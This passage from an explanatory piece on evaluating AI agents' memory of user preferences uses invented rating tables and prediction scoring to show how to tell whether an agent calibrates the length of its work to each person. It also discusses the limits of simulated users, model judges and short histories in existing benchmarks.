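Suppose a company tests two memory systems, A and B, on supplier comparisons. For each row of the table, 100 people who prefer short comparisons and 100 who prefer thorough ones rate the output. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Short group: too little / right / too much | Thorough group: too little / right / too much | "Too much" minus "too little" | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
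| No history | 4 / 40 / 56 | 52 / 44 / 4 | +4 | 42% |
| Irrelevant history | 3 / 39 / 58 | 46 / 49 / 5 | +14 | 44% |
| System A, own history | 12 / 74 / 14 | 20 / 72 / 8 | −10 | 73% |
| System A, opposite history | 2 / 15 / 83 | 81 / 17 / 2 | +2 | 16% |
| System B, own history | 3 / 41 / 56 | 54 / 43 / 3 | +2 | 42% |

System B gives too much to most people who want short work and too little to most people who want thorough work. It still looks well calibrated on average, because 59 people got too much and 57 got too little, so anyone who chose a system by its average error would prefer it to System A. But it does no better than an agent with no history. It may turn every history into a note like "appreciates clear, well-organised reports" and then send everyone two pages.

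System A's ratings are 42% correct with no history, 73% with the person's own history, and 16% with the opposite history. Together, the rise and the fall show that it responds to the reactions in the record. If each wrong rating is off by one level and carries the same penalty as in the earlier example (4 units for too little, 2 for too much), the average penalty is 0.86 units per person with their own history and 1.72 with no history.

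The rise from 42% to 44% with an irrelevant history is probably noise, because with 200 ratings in each row, the standard error of the difference between two rows is about 5 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take roughly 1,600 ratings per row.

The tester can then check where System A applies what it has learned. This table shows the average level it delivers, from 1 to 3, depending on the history it sees. (These figures are invented too.)

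| Request | After a history of short work | After a history of thorough work | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another supplier comparison | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| First contract review | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Comparison that now goes to auditors | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

With the inputs assumed earlier, comparisons should influence a contract review about a fifth as much as they influence another comparison, so the expected gap in the second row is 0.3. A gap of 1.3 suggests overgeneralization. In the third row, if the news about the auditors has a 90% chance of resetting the level, as it did for the engineer whose reports went to a regulator, the gap should be only about 0.15. The agent seems to be relying on an outdated inference.

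If the ratings show that people who like short comparisons also like short contract reviews, the wide gap in the second row is correct and the assumed inputs were wrong.

### Predicting reactions already on file

A company that can't run such an experiment can test the estimate on reactions it has already recorded. The agent goes through the record in order and, before seeing each reaction, predicts with a probability what the manager will do next. The tester compares these predictions with ones based on the default level.

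After the accepted comparison and the cut in April, the agent's probabilities for the three levels were 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01. Suppose it then delivers a third level 2 comparison. With the likelihoods used earlier, the chance that she cuts it in half is:

- using her history, 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.48
- using the default, 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.24

If she cuts it, the estimate based on her history gave that outcome twice the probability the default did. If she doesn't, the default did better, with 0.76 against 0.52. One reaction is weak evidence, but over many reactions the tester can average the logarithms of the probabilities each method gave to what she actually did. The method with the higher average predicts her better.

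This test covers only the levels that the agent has actually delivered.

### Simulated users, model judges and short histories

As of early December 2026, no public benchmark appears to measure target levels directly. The three-sentence limit in *MultiSessionCollab* and the minimum shop rating in *VitaBench 2.0* come close, but each covers a single requirement that an agent can miss in only one direction.

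Simulated users are a particular problem for this subject. Those in *MultiSessionCollab* enforce their preferences in every answer, whereas a busy manager puts up with an extra page and says nothing. Those in *VitaBench 2.0* are instructed to reply "whatever" or "you decide" when an agent asks about their preferences. Neither kind is short of time or works out what it wants by reading a draft. Mehri and colleagues left coding out of their benchmark because the simulated users didn't behave reliably on tasks that complex.

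A model judge can check whether a shop's rating is above 4.3, but it has much less evidence for deciding whether six pages were too many for a particular manager. If it favours longer answers in general, it will score the extra length as higher quality. In *VitaBench 2.0*, GPT-4.1 played the user and judged the agent, so a mistaken idea of what people want could affect both roles.

Real histories are still short. The 13 developers averaged fewer than 13 sessions each from which to build a skill, and the 19 people in the human study had only three sessions with each agent. Personal skills began to help at around six related sessions. A manager who asks for one supplier comparison a month would need half a year to reach six, and by then some of her early reactions may be out of date.
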